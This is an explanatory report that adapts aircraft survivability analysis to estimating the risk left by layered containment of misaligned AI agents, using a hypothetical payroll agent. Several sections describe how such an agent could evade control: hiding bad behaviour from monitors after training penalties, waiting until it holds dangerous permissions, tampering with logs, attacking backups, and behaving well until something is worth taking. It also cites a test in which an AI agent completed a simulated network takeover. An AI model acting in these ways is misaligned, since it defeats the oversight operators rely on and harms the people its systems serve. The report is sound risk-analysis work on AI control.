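# Applying aircraft survivability analysis to the containment of misaligned AI agents

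## What do survivability engineers measure, and what is AI containment?

Aircraft survivability engineering is the branch of aeronautical engineering that tries to keep military aircraft flying under enemy fire. Engineers split the chance of losing an aircraft into the chance that a weapon hits it and the chance that the hit brings it down. They estimate each from tests, combat records and computer models, then look for affordable ways to reduce either one.

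AI containment is younger and less settled than aircraft survivability analysis. It covers the technical and human measures meant to keep an AI agent from causing serious harm if it pursues goals or uses methods that its operators did not intend. Operators usually combine several of these measures, none of which works every time, and want to know how much risk remains with all of them in place. Survivability engineers have worked on a roughly similar problem since the early 1970s, so their methods might also apply to containment.

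Nobody appears to have published a full application of aircraft survivability analysis to AI containment. Bryant's *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability* takes a smaller step, extending the analysis from missiles to computer attacks on aircraft. It keeps the structure of the old definitions but replaces the physical hit with the activation of malicious code inside the aircraft's own systems. For AI agents, much of the comparison has to rest on analogy, with made-up numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

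### From Vietnam losses to a design requirement

Between February 1962 and October 1973 the US Air Force lost 2,254 fixed-wing aircraft in Southeast Asia, 1,737 of them in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy and Marine Corps also lost many aircraft. American crews faced SA-2 missiles, missile-armed Soviet-built fighters, and much improved anti-aircraft guns. The National Research Council's *Future Air Force Needs for Survivability* (2006) calls the war "the real crucible" for aircraft meant to get through such defences.

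In 1971 the armed services set up a Joint Technical Coordinating Group on Aircraft Survivability. Its main aim was to make survivability a design discipline, so that engineers would work on it before an aircraft was built. Dale Atkinson (2000), in *Professor Ball Receives Art Stein Award*, traces the group directly to the Vietnam losses. Earlier remedies had come one at a time. In a profile of another veteran of the field, Atkinson mentions a young Air Force lieutenant who proposed filling a helicopter's fuel tanks with foam to make them explode less often, and the foam worked. Records of battle damage then informed later designs. Army Aviation credits the data collected on UH-1 helicopters in Vietnam for the two engines, redundant hydraulics and compressible crew seats of their successor, the UH-60.

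The Department of Defense required survivability engineering in its contracts through a military standard, MIL-STD-2069. The standard's opening paragraph, which appears in EverySpec's *Requirements for Aircraft Nonnuclear Survivability Program*, cites the cost of modern aircraft and the loss of aircraft, people and fighting capability in recent combat. Novak (1986), in *A case study of a combat aircraft's single hit vulnerability*, a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, lists the ten tasks that contractors had to carry out. They began by identifying the threats the aircraft would meet on its missions and describing its geometry. Next they worked out which functions it needed to fly and do its job, and how each component might fail. They then assessed vulnerability, susceptibility and overall survivability, weighed the cost of improvements, and planned for repairing combat damage.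 Novak argues for starting early mostly because changing a design on paper costs far less than modifying a finished airframe. In 1997, a guidance handbook, MIL-HDBK-2069, *Aircraft Survivability*, replaced the standard.

Robert Ball, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, did much of the teaching. He started the first regular university course on combat survivability in 1977, and his course notes grew into a textbook, published in 1985 with a second edition in 2003. Atkinson reports that the book had sold about 10,000 copies by 2000 and that Ball had taught around 4,000 officers, officials and industry staff. In fiscal year 1987, Congress began requiring major weapons systems to go through realistic vulnerability tests before they could move past low-rate production. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, records that a Joint Aircraft Survivability Program replaced the coordinating group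 in 2003. A current Defense Department online course, DSIAC's *Aircraft Combat Survivability 101*, still introduces the subject using the terms susceptibility and vulnerability.

### One encounter

Ball's second edition, which the National Research Council quotes, defines survivability as an aircraft's ability "to avoid or withstand" a man-made hostile environment. The field's two main quantities are susceptibility, the inability to avoid the enemy's guns, missiles and radars, and vulnerability, the inability to withstand their effects. Speed, a small radar signature and clever routing reduce susceptibility, while spare components, armour and fire suppression reduce vulnerability.

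Each quantity becomes a probability once the analyst fixes a particular encounter. Susceptibility is then P(H), the probability of a hit. Vulnerability is P(K|H), the probability of a kill given a hit, where the vertical bar means "given that". Survivability in one encounter is whatever remains:

P(S) = 1 − P(H) × P(K|H)

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that P(H) = 0.2 and P(K|H) = 0.5, and that a hundred aircraft go through the same encounter. On average, the defences hit twenty and bring down ten of those. The chance of loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so survivability is 90%. The ninety survivors are the eighty aircraft that were not hit and the ten that were hit but kept flying. Multiplying the two chances of success, 0.8 and 0.5, gives 40%, which is wrong because an aircraft survives if it either avoids being hit or withstands the hit.

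P(K|H) counts only aircraft that have been hit, so the multiplication works even if hits and losses are not independent. But the product gives the probability of losing an aircraft only if nothing except a hit can bring it down and both probabilities refer to the same kind of hit. If the tests used small fragments and the enemy fires large warheads, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 is not a valid estimate of that probability.

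Improving one factor can worsen the other. The National Research Council points out that modern aircraft are thin-skinned and fragile, and that designing them to be harder to hit can, in some ways, make them easier to destroy when they are hit.

In computer security, "vulnerability" usually means a flaw that lets an attacker in, which is closer to what aircraft engineers call susceptibility. Bryant warns that the two professions use several key words very differently and that neither is likely to give up its own usage. From here on, "vulnerability" means the chance of loss after a hit, as it does in aircraft engineering.

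### What counts as a loss

K stands for "kill", which the formula does not define. Bryant distinguishes an attrition kill, in which the aircraft is permanently lost, from a mission kill, in which it returns without completing its mission. Novak uses three categories (attrition, mission abort and forced landing) and grades attrition by the time between the hit and the loss of control. In a KK kill the aircraft disintegrates at once. A K kill puts it out of control within 30 seconds, an A kill within 5 minutes, and a B kill at 30 minutes. In the 1980s government and industry usually evaluated designs at the five-minute level. These times matter to a pilot, who may be able to get back over friendly territory in 30 minutes but almost never in 30 seconds.

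Of the hundred aircraft in the earlier example, twenty are hit early on the way to a distant target. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten of the twenty are out of control within 30 minutes, seven of them within 5 minutes and four of those within 30 seconds. Another six turn back damaged and land safely, and the remaining four finish the mission.

| What the analyst counts as a loss | Aircraft lost, of 100 | P(K\|H) | Survivability |
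|---|---|---|---|
| Out of control within 30 seconds | 4 | 0.20 | 96% |
| Out of control within 5 minutes | 7 | 0.35 | 93% |
| Out of control within 30 minutes | 10 | 0.50 | 90% |
| Crashed or turned back | 16 | 0.80 | 84% |

The aircraft, the enemy and the hits are the same in every row, so "90% survivability" means nothing unless the analyst specifies what happened to the other 10%. The analyst has to do this before calculating, because someone who chose afterwards could pick the row that makes the design look best.

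The choice also changes which parts of the aircraft matter. Novak cites an attack aircraft's weapons delivery system, which the mission needs on the bombing run but not during take-off, climb or cruise. Damage to it never brings the aircraft down, so an attrition analysis excludes it, but it may dominate a mission analysis. Bryant expects most successful cyberattacks on aircraft to end in mission kills, because so much of the equipment on board serves the mission, but still gives priority to the rarer attacks that could destroy the aircraft. That priority rests on a judgement about which loss is worse, which cannot be derived from probabilities.

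### Misaligned agents and the layers around them

In this report, a misaligned agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and pursues goals or uses methods its operators did not intend. An agent can be misaligned without intending harm, for example if it completes its assigned task by a method its operators would have forbidden.

Google DeepMind draws the boundary a little differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include a bias the model has absorbed like an instinct and harm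 that the model makes no attempt to hide. They distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a human user directs the system to do damage, and from mistakes, where the system does not know what its actions will lead to. For example, an agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

The distinction between misalignment and mistakes has a counterpart in aviation. Ball's definition of survivability covers only a *man-made hostile* environment, so bad weather and worn bearings belong to other branches of engineering. Shah and colleagues likewise leave AI mistakes to ordinary safety practice, such as testing and staged deployment, because mistakes involve no adversary. They treat a misaligned AI as an adversary. Like an enemy gunner, it may seek out a system's weakest part, which weather and wear do not do.

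Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model not to pursue the wrong goals. Developers would need to judge the model's behaviour more accurately, use those judgements to shape the model, and find out which situations the training has to cover. AI would help with the judging, because supervision gets harder as the system becomes more capable than its supervisors. The second line of defence is in the system around the model, and is meant to prevent severe harm even if the training has failed. It borrows from computer security and treats the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has a pass to the building and may be working for someone else. The main examples are monitoring and access control. Shah and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory and expect it to change.

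A fuller list of containment layers is easiest to follow through an example. A hypothetical company has an AI agent work overnight to fix bugs in its payroll software.

Training comes first, and the developer does it long before the company switches the agent on. Restricted permissions limit what the agent can do. For example, it may read and edit a copy of the code but not open salary records or move money. Isolation means that the agent runs on a machine with no connection to the internet or to the rest of the company's network. While the agent works, a monitor (often another AI model) examines its actions and blocks or flags suspicious ones. Human review means that a person checks certain steps, such as putting the repaired code into use. A shutdown system halts the agent and cancels its credentials if something looks wrong. The last measure is recovery, which restores the software and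 data from copies made before the agent started.

Training is the model-level line of defence. The other six fit best in the system-level line, since they are supposed to work whatever the model's goals are. Isolation, shutdown and recovery are not among the examples Shah and colleagues give for that second line, but they fit the reason given for having it.

The two lines can also interfere with each other. During training, a developer could penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. Shah and colleagues advise caution, because the model might learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The first line would then look stronger, while the monitor in the second would miss some of that behaviour. Whether layers tend to fail together in other ways is a separate, large question.

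As with aircraft, the value of each layer depends on the defined loss, which is the outcome that analysts agree in advance to count as a loss. If the payroll company's defined loss is that staff do not get paid on Friday, recovery may be its best protection, since a clean backup of the software gets payroll working again by Thursday. But if the defined loss is that salary records leave the company, the same backup does not help, because restoring a database does not retrieve a copy that is already outside. Shah and colleagues use a much higher threshold, incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Layers could be very good at preventing such incidents and still let payroll data out every month.

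## Which part of an AI deployment corresponds to the aircraft?

Before the payroll company can estimate its risk the way an aircraft designer would, it has to decide what counts as the aircraft. There are two plausible answers, and an extra safety check helps the company under one but can make things worse under the other.

### The agent as attacker or as target

If the aircraft is whatever the company wants to protect (its salary records, its link to the bank and Friday's pay run), then the agent is the enemy missile. A hit is a harmful action that reaches one of those systems, and a kill is the defined loss. To cause that loss, the agent has to get past the restricted permissions, the isolation, the monitor and the human reviewer, any one of which can stop it. Adding a layer gives the company another chance to stop the agent, and at worst the new layer catches nothing, as long as it does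 not weaken the others or open a new way in.

That condition can fail. Bryant suggests running several versions of an aircraft's software side by side on virtual machines, so that one attack does not disable them all. But he warns that an attacker who reaches the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, controls every one of them.

The comparison can also be reversed, so that the agent's harmful attempt is the aircraft and the company's oversight is the air defence. Military planners describe an engagement as a kill chain, an ordered series of events that must all happen for an attack to succeed. *Kill Chain & the EW Framework*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, calls the chain "sequential and brittle" and lists five links for air defence: detect, track, identify, engage and kill. If the radar never detects the aircraft, the later steps can't happen, and if the operators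 misidentify it, they may not fire.

Oversight of an agent works in a similar way. A person or a program must notice the action, recognise it as harmful, escalate it to someone who can intervene, and stop it in time. As an invented example, suppose each step works 95% of the time when the one before it has worked. The chance that all four work is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the company fails to stop about 19% of harmful attempts. Stopping 95% of attempts would require each step to work about 98.7% of the time.

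A chain with more steps is less likely to succeed. A second Academy lesson, USAFA ECE's *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber*, divides air defence into eight steps, including combining data from several sensors and deciding whether to engage. If each step had the same invented 95% chance of success, all eight would succeed only 66% of the time.

It also matters where the chain breaks. The lesson advises aircrews to break it as early as possible, because a crew that avoids detection never has to deal with the later steps, while a crew that has to defeat a missile's guidance is already under attack. The payroll company is in the position of the air defense, so an early break is worse for it. If it never notices a harmful action, the agent can do the same thing the next night, whereas if it notices but stops the action too late, it at least knows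 to shut the agent down and check the backups.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool the company built for the last of the four steps. It tracks model workloads across OpenAI's research infrastructure and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to notice, recognise or escalate the problem, so a fast stop helps very little if an alert sits unread for an hour. OpenAI also designed the tool to stop model output if the tool itself goes down. This removes one way the four steps could fail, but presumably it sometimes interrupts harmless work.

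### Layers made of steps

A real deployment contains both structures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a row of layers: alignment of the model itself, isolated test environments, safeguards that block certain outputs, and monitoring. Each layer is also a chain of steps. At the payroll company, human review stops a bad change only if the change reaches the reviewer and the reviewer reads it properly, understands what it would do, and rejects it before it goes live.

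The two structures are linked by the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a layer fails to stop. If the four-step chain above describes the company's monitoring, the monitoring layer's miss rate is 19%. An analyst would calculate each layer's miss rate from the chain inside it, and then work out what gets through the whole row.

An extra check can be a new layer or just a new step, depending on how the company connects it to the existing checks. Say the company hires a second reviewer, each reviewer spots 80% of bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either reviewer can reject a change, the second reviewer is a new layer, and together they stop 96% of bad changes. If both must agree to reject a change, the second reviewer is a new step, and they stop only 64%, which is worse than one reviewer alone.

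Air defences also combine layers and chains. USAFA ECE describes networks that use radars on several frequency bands, so that no single technique defeats them all. An aircraft may evade one radar, but another sensor or command route can keep the kill chain intact. The weak points are the command centres that many of these chains pass through. Without them, the network can break up into isolated radars and missile batteries.

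From here on, the protected systems are the aircraft and the agent is the threat. The defined loss happens to the protected systems, so P(H) and P(K|H) keep their usual meanings and it is clear where backups enter the calculation. If the agent's attempt were the aircraft, "survivability" would mean the chance that the harm gets through, and a good safety measure would lower it. The chain of noticing, recognising, escalating and stopping is still useful for working out how often a particular layer fails.

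### The closest precedent

No one has published a full application of aircraft survivability analysis to AI agents, so the closest precedent is William Bryant's work on cyberattacks against aircraft in flight. Bryant, a former deputy chief information security officer of the US Air Force, developed the method with the textbook author Robert Ball. Aerospace America reports that the two introduced it in the *Journal of Aircraft Survivability* in 2020. *Applying the Tenets of Aircraft Combat Survivability to Achieve Cyber Resilience* (Barnett, 2022) also brought cyber threats into a survivability framework.

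Bryant keeps the aircraft as the thing to protect and also keeps the kill chain. In his cyber version, an adversary with a working weapon looks for the aircraft, finds it in cyberspace, chooses a route in and launches the code, implants it, and triggers it. The resulting malfunctions then kill the aircraft or its mission. Every step through the trigger belongs to susceptibility, and the final kill belongs to vulnerability. Because the attacker must complete every step, a longer chain helps the defender, who has to break only one.

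Bryant also keeps most of the remedies, though some of them change. Aircraft designers place a component and its spare apart so that a single hit does not destroy both. Distance does not help if the two are identical computers and the same piece of code can disable both, so he wants them to differ as well. Recovery gets easier, because a crew cannot rebuild a wing in the air but could reload clean software, perhaps a basic version just good enough to get home.

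Cyber weapons are harder to analyze than explosives and fragments. The effects of explosives and fragments follow physical laws, engineers can repeat them in a laboratory, and analysts can learn from a century of air combat. Cyber weapons had no such record when Bryant made the comparison, because nobody had used them against aircraft on a large scale. Their effects were also hard to predict, and an attacker would probably try to hide them.

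A misaligned agent resembles Bryant's cyber weapon more than it resembles a missile, because it causes malfunctions that the operator may not notice. Unlike the cyber weapon, the agent has already been given access by the operator, so much of the work of finding the target and getting in is done before anything goes wrong. The agent can also try something else if its first attempt fails, whereas Bryant's weapon is a package of code aimed at a particular system. Bryant's early steps would therefore need new definitions, and some might have probabilities close to one.

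Bryant asks experts to estimate the probability of each step as a 90% interval, a range that they are 90% confident contains the true value. In his worked example, the average chance of a kill was 16%, with an interval from 13% to 20%. The same experts then rescored the attack with an intrusion detector added to the aircraft's main avionics network. They lowered their estimate of the chance of a successful implant from 66% to 30% and did not change the other steps, and the chance of a kill fell to 7%.

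Bryant describes this as a tool for finding the best mitigations, "not a prediction", and the arithmetic supports that use. The detector cuts the risk by a little more than half whatever the other five estimates are, because they appear in the calculations both with and without it. The 16% figure depends on all six estimates. Its interval may also understate the uncertainty, since its width matches a simulation in which the experts' errors on different steps are unrelated. If all six true values were at the bottom of their ranges, the chance of a kill would be about 10%, and if all were at the top, about 26%. An AI company that borrowed the method could therefore have more confidence in a comparison between two designs than in a claim that either is safe enough, though the comparison would still depend on the experts being right about the detector.

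Bryant's later work concentrates on where the numbers come from: "The problem isn't the math—it's the inputs" (Bryant, 2024). *Modeling Cyber Survivability* splits an attack on an imaginary drone into two small steps, which together have a 37% chance of success, and feeds the result into a simulated mission. Over 50 runs, 10 drones were lost without the cyberattack and 42 with it. The average number of targets struck fell from 4.4 out of five to 2.5. A simulation like this lets a commander see how an attack's probability of success affects drone losses and targets struck, but it can't correct a bad initial estimate.

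In *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, Bryant (2025) estimates only the probability that an attack succeeds once the adversary has decided to try it, and treats this as the equivalent of P(H). He leaves it to intelligence experts to judge whether the adversary will try. For inputs, he prefers historical data, then simple models built from expert surveys, then direct expert judgement. As an example of historical data, he uses 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information out of the US defence establishment between 1985 and 2017. He calculates that even if nine out of ten such insiders were never caught, the chance that any given person is one would be about 1 in 100,000. For a system operated by 200 people, the chance that at least one of them is such an insider would then be about 0.002.

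The headcount calculation would be badly wrong for 200 copies of one AI model, since they may all have the same motives. Bryant also assumes independence when he combines alternative routes of attack. He says the method still needs testing on real, complex systems.

### Does the comparison suit AI?

In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, Buck Shlegeris, who works on safety measures against misaligned AI, considers several fields that might serve as models for this work. He does not discuss aircraft survivability, but his comments on neighbouring fields are relevant to it.

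He finds the closest match in protection against insider threats, such as bank tellers who steal customers' money or engineers who sabotage their employer's code. Like an employee, an AI agent has only the access that someone has given it, and has a lot to lose if caught. Employers can also arrange the work to leave less room for harm. He mentions giving engineers a narrow set of commands for routine repairs and applying extra scrutiny whenever they need to go beyond it. He thinks, though, that people in this field mostly judge their defences by checklists, common sense and some trial attacks. They could help the payroll company choose its layers, but would be much less help in estimating the remaining risk.

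Adversarial risk analysis is more useful on that point. It uses game theory to plan security against an opponent who responds as well as possible. Los Angeles airport has used it to randomise where it puts security resources. Shlegeris thinks it is probably the field closest to his own in method, but that it works best on problems like scheduling coast guard patrols, where planners know roughly how long each trip takes and how likely a patrol is to catch a criminal nearby. With AI, the defenders know less about what their opponent can do.

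Shlegeris disagrees with the many people in AI safety who see safety engineering as the most relevant model. He credits it with the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably, which is why they favor it. But safety engineers mostly do not face an adversary, and adversarial failures are a large part of his concern about AI. Safety engineers also deal mainly with unexpected interactions between the components of a complex system, and he expects AI systems to have much less structure that humans designed and can follow.

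Survivability engineering assumes an enemy by definition and expects that enemy to adapt. USAFA ECE, for example, teaches jamming and protection against jamming as responses to each other. Survivability engineering may therefore offer some of the rigour that Shlegeris admires in safety engineering, without assuming that nobody is trying to make the system fail.

The analogy is weaker after the hit. A gunner chooses when to fire and where to aim, but once the warhead has exploded, an analyst can treat the damage as a matter of physics and chance. A misaligned agent may still be running after its first harmful action, and may then attack the backups. Unless the agent is shut down first, the payroll company would have to estimate P(K|H) against an opponent that is still making decisions, and the traditional methods for calculating vulnerability were not built for that.

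The objection about parts depends partly on what counts as the aircraft. Shlegeris thinks an AI deployment has "vastly fewer moving parts" than an ordinary computer security problem, and that people understand those parts far less well. When a reader asked why the model's many parameters did not count as parts, he replied that thinking of a model that way does not help, so one ends up reasoning about the model as a whole. That would be a serious problem if the model were the aircraft. Here the aircraft is the payroll database, the bank link and the backups, which people designed and can analyze part by part, much as they can a fuel system.

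P(H) then becomes the difficult term to estimate. Nobody can calculate from a parts list how often an agent will attempt something harmful or get it past a monitor, especially when the monitor is also an AI model. The company would have to measure the agent and monitor together, and the result might not hold for the next model. OpenAI raises a similar concern in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) about safety cases, the structured arguments that other industries use to show that a system is safe enough to operate. The company treats them as something to work towards, and says that new complexity at each level of AI capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

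Some researchers argue that classic methods based on component failures or probabilities cannot deal with loss of control over AI, and that the field needs new techniques, possibly including new forms of probabilistic risk assessment. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) report that view in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and use a different technique from safety engineering, System-Theoretic Process Analysis. In this technique, an analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and looks for ways in which control could become unsafe, even when every component works as intended. An analyst who starts from a list of things that can break could miss such cases. For example, if the payroll agent deletes records that it has permission to delete, the staff may go unpaid even though no layer has malfunctioned. The analyst therefore has to count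 the deletion itself as a hit.

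## How is the probability of a loss divided among successive layers?

Aircraft analysts usually estimate P(H) by listing the events that must happen before a weapon hits the aircraft, estimating a probability for each, and multiplying the probabilities. The payroll company could do the same for its layers, as long as each layer's probability describes only the cases that the earlier layers have let through.

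### From an active weapon to a lost aircraft

Bryant sets out six events for guns and missiles, starting when an aircraft enters the combat zone. A weapon is active and searching (A). Its sensors detect the aircraft (D). The enemy tracks the aircraft, works out where to aim, and launches (L). The missile flies to an intercept (I), its warhead hits the aircraft (H), and the hit kills it (K). The probability of a kill is then:

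P(K) = P(A) × P(D|A) × P(L|D) × P(I|L) × P(H|I) × P(K|H)

The first five factors multiply to P(H), so this is the earlier formula, P(H) × P(K|H), with P(H) split into steps. Bryant counts a hit by any of the warhead's damage mechanisms, such as fragments, so the missile itself does not have to touch the aircraft. In the National Research Council's version of the chain, the last link is a fuse that senses the target and sets off the warhead.

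In the earlier example, the defences hit twenty of a hundred aircraft and brought down ten. Invented figures for the other events complete the chain:

| Event | Factor | Aircraft affected, of 100 | Probability, given the event before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon is active and searching | P(A) | 80 | 0.80 |
| It detects the aircraft | P(D\|A) | 60 | 0.75 |
| The enemy launches | P(L\|D) | 40 | 0.67 |
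| The missile reaches an intercept | P(I\|L) | 25 | 0.63 |
| The warhead hits | P(H\|I) | 20 | 0.80 |
| The hit kills | P(K\|H) | 10 | 0.50 |

The warhead hits in 80% of intercepts, but it hits 20% of all the aircraft. Only the 80% belongs in the chain. An analyst who used 20% there would count the earlier events twice and get a P(H) of 5% instead of 20%.

The number of events is a matter of convention. The National Research Council uses four and USAFA ECE uses five. Splitting an event in two does not change the product if the estimates are right, because the two new factors must multiply to the old one. But people filling in a longer list may give each new event a plausible probability such as 0.8, which lowers the estimated risk without any new evidence.

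### Estimating each factor

P(A) depends on which weapons the enemy has and where they are, which analysts estimate mostly from intelligence. Detection depends more on physics. USAFA ECE explains that a radar's maximum detection range grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross section, a measure of how much radar energy the aircraft reflects back. Cutting the cross section to a sixteenth therefore halves the range and quarters the area the radar covers. Analysts can then work out how much of a planned route still lies within range.

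The probability of a launch depends partly on timing. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (Adams, Kyer, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as successful only if it finishes in time, so a radar that detects the aircraft too late has failed. Analysts can simulate the intercept from the motion of the missile and aircraft, and engineers can test fuses and warheads. Estimating P(K|H), the probability that a hit kills the aircraft, requires a model of the aircraft's own parts.

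*A General Effectiveness Methodology for Aircraft Survivability Assessments* (1987) describes a hierarchy of computer models that estimate detection, acquisition, launch, intercept and kill, and then convert the result for one encounter into losses over a mission. Kim, Kim and Lee (2011) used a rougher method in *Evaluation of the Combat Aircraft Susceptibility Against Surface-Based Threat*. They gave weighted scores to the factors behind susceptibility for aircraft such as the F-16 facing an SA-10 missile, ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and used the results for qualitative comparisons.

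Adams and colleagues suggest starting with expert judgement and replacing it with data from tests and operations as the data come in. An AI company could do the same, though it would probably rely on expert judgement for longer.

### Two formulas that look alike

For any three events, the probability that all of them happen is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is always correct. The simpler formula P(A) × P(B) × P(C) is reliable only if the events are independent, meaning that learning that some of them happened does not change the probability of the others.

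The probability that a kill chain succeeds can be calculated with the chain rule, which multiplies the probabilities of each step given the steps before it. Each of Bryant's factors is conditional only on the event just before it, which is enough because an enemy who has launched at a detected aircraft must already have had an active weapon. Adams and colleagues make the same point about a six-step chain the US military uses (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess). The steps are not independent, since each can succeed only if all the previous ones have. With illustrative conditional probabilities of 0.9 for each of the first three steps and 0.8 for each of the rest, the whole chain has a 37.3% chance of success. Their model treats each step as either a success or a failure, so it cannot distinguish a good track from a barely adequate one, although the difference may well affect the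 next step.

The probability that a harmful action gets past two safety layers is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the actions the first let through. It is easy to use the second layer's overall miss rate by mistake. Suppose the payroll company tests its monitor and its human reviewer on the same 1,000 harmful actions, and each misses 100. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 10% gives an estimate that 1% of harmful actions would get past both. But if the reviewer missed 50 of the 100 actions that the monitor missed, her miss rate on those actions is 50%. The joint miss rate is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, which is five times the first estimate.

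This also affects upgrades. If the company buys a better monitor that catches the easy cases, the reviewer sees fewer, harder cases, and her old conditional miss rate no longer applies. The experts in Bryant's worked example changed only one factor when they added an intrusion detector to the aircraft. That may have been right for that design, but analysts should check each time whether the other factors stay the same.

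### A chain for an agent

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent chain for a misaligned agent. A simple one, built here by analogy, has four events: the agent attempts something harmful, it has the access it needs, no layer stops it, and nobody can undo the harm in time.

P(loss) = P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt, access) × P(not undone | attempt, access, not stopped)

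The first three factors make up P(H), and the last is P(K|H). If several layers could stop the agent, the third factor is the rate at which they all miss it.

Suppose the payroll company defines a loss as staff not getting paid on Friday, and calculates the risk for one night's work. Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss per night.

The 0.2 may be too low if the company takes it from records showing that the agent has the dangerous permission on one night in five. Those records give P(access), but the chain requires P(access | attempt). The two are equal if the agent misbehaves at random. If it waits until it has the permission, P(access | attempt) is 1 and the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. An enemy gunner also waits for a good shot, but the agent may know the company's permissions better than a gunner knows an aircraft's route.

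The last factor has a similar problem. The company may have restored its database in nineteen of twenty drills, but harm that gets past a monitor and a reviewer is probably harder to spot than the faults in a drill. The clean backups may be gone by the time anyone notices it.

The four-event chain assumes a fixed order of events. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies the ideas of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson to AI and shares its title with her book. Its author worked on loss-of-control risk models at the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. The essay describes loss of control as often starting with a breach of one level of oversight and then escalating, because a capable agent can act on the people and systems meant to control it. Tampering with logs, for example, weakens every later check that depends on them. The chain therefore suits a single harmful action with a clear beginning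 and end, but it poorly describes an agent that spends months weakening its overseers, because the probabilities would change during that time.

### Many sorties, many tasks

Repeating a small risk increases the total chance of a loss. *Methodology for Assessing Survivability Tradeoffs in the Preliminary Design Process* (Soban and Mavris, 2000) cites a study based on data from the 1991 Gulf War. In that study, raising an aircraft's chance of surviving each sortie from 98% to 99% increased the share of the force left after 51 sorties from 36% (0.98⁵¹) to 60% (0.99⁵¹). Over the same period, a force of 100 aircraft could attack 3,970 targets instead of 3,151.

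If each exposure carries a probability of loss p, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one loss in N exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss on each task, and companies give it a million tasks. The average number of losses is one, but the chance of at least one loss is 63%, because sometimes there are two or more. To keep that chance to 1%, the risk per task would have to be about one in a hundred million.

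The same average risk can arise in another way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is misaligned, that a misaligned model causes a loss once in 10,000 tasks, and that an aligned model never does. The average risk per task is then 0.01 × 0.0001, again one in a million. But the tasks are no longer independent, because they all depend on whether the model is misaligned.

| Over a million tasks | Independent tasks | One shared cause |
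|---|---|---|
| Average risk per task | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Chance of at least one loss | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of losses | 1 | 1 |
| Average number, if there are any | 1.6 | 100 |

Which column is worse depends on how the loss is defined. If a single loss is irreparable, as when salary records leave the company, a 63% chance is far worse than a 1% chance. If the company could survive a loss on one night but not on a hundred, the shared cause may be the greater danger.

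A misaligned model causes its first loss after 10,000 tasks on average, so a company that notices that loss and shuts the agent down avoids nearly all of the other ninety-nine losses. After 10,000 tasks without a loss, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 1% to about 0.4%. But this assumes that a misaligned model fails at a steady rate, and an agent that behaves well until it has something worth taking would produce the same record.

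If layers tend to miss the same actions, their joint miss rate is higher than the product of their separate rates. But if tasks share an uncertain level of risk, the chance of at least one loss is lower than the formula for independent tasks gives for the same average risk. An analyst who assumes independence everywhere will therefore underestimate how often the layers fail together, and may overestimate the chance of ever seeing a loss.

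### Two estimates of one probability

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) shows how far a chain of estimates can differ from a direct test. The paper proposes common minimum thresholds at which AI companies would have to add safeguards. (This is Matthew Ball, not Robert Ball, who wrote the survivability textbook.) Its part on cyberattacks concerns people who misuse AI, not misaligned agents, but the arithmetic is the same. It estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success.

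For one type of attack, the takeover of a company's network, the paper divides success into eight phases, from reconnaissance to final impact. The conditional probabilities are 1.00, 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.65, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and their product is 0.084. End-to-end evidence comes from a test range, a practice network where an AI agent must complete a 32-step attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity and call the sevenfold difference an "open modelling question".

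As the paper points out, the product is the chain rule, provided that each number is the probability of passing that phase after passing all the earlier ones. So the error must come from the inputs, which describe something different from what the test measured.

Some of the difference comes from the scenario. The phase estimates come from a 2025 study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, while the range tests a network takeover, in which different phases are hard. Anterola and colleagues varied the probabilities of the two phases that are hardest on the range, but the product stayed between about 0.05 and 0.12. The range also gives every attempt the same fixed way in. If that makes the second phase certain to succeed, its probability rises from 0.60 to 1 and the product rises to 0.14. If the range also has no counterpart to the last phase,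 where ransomware criminals make their money, the product rises to 0.17, which still leaves more than a threefold gap.

Luck could account for some of the rest, because ten attempts are few. If the true probability were 0.17, six or more successes in ten would happen only about 0.3% of the time. But an earlier evaluation of the same model found three successes in ten, and a result at least that good would happen about a quarter of the time. The size of the remaining gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of evaluation, and Anterola and colleagues use the more recent one.

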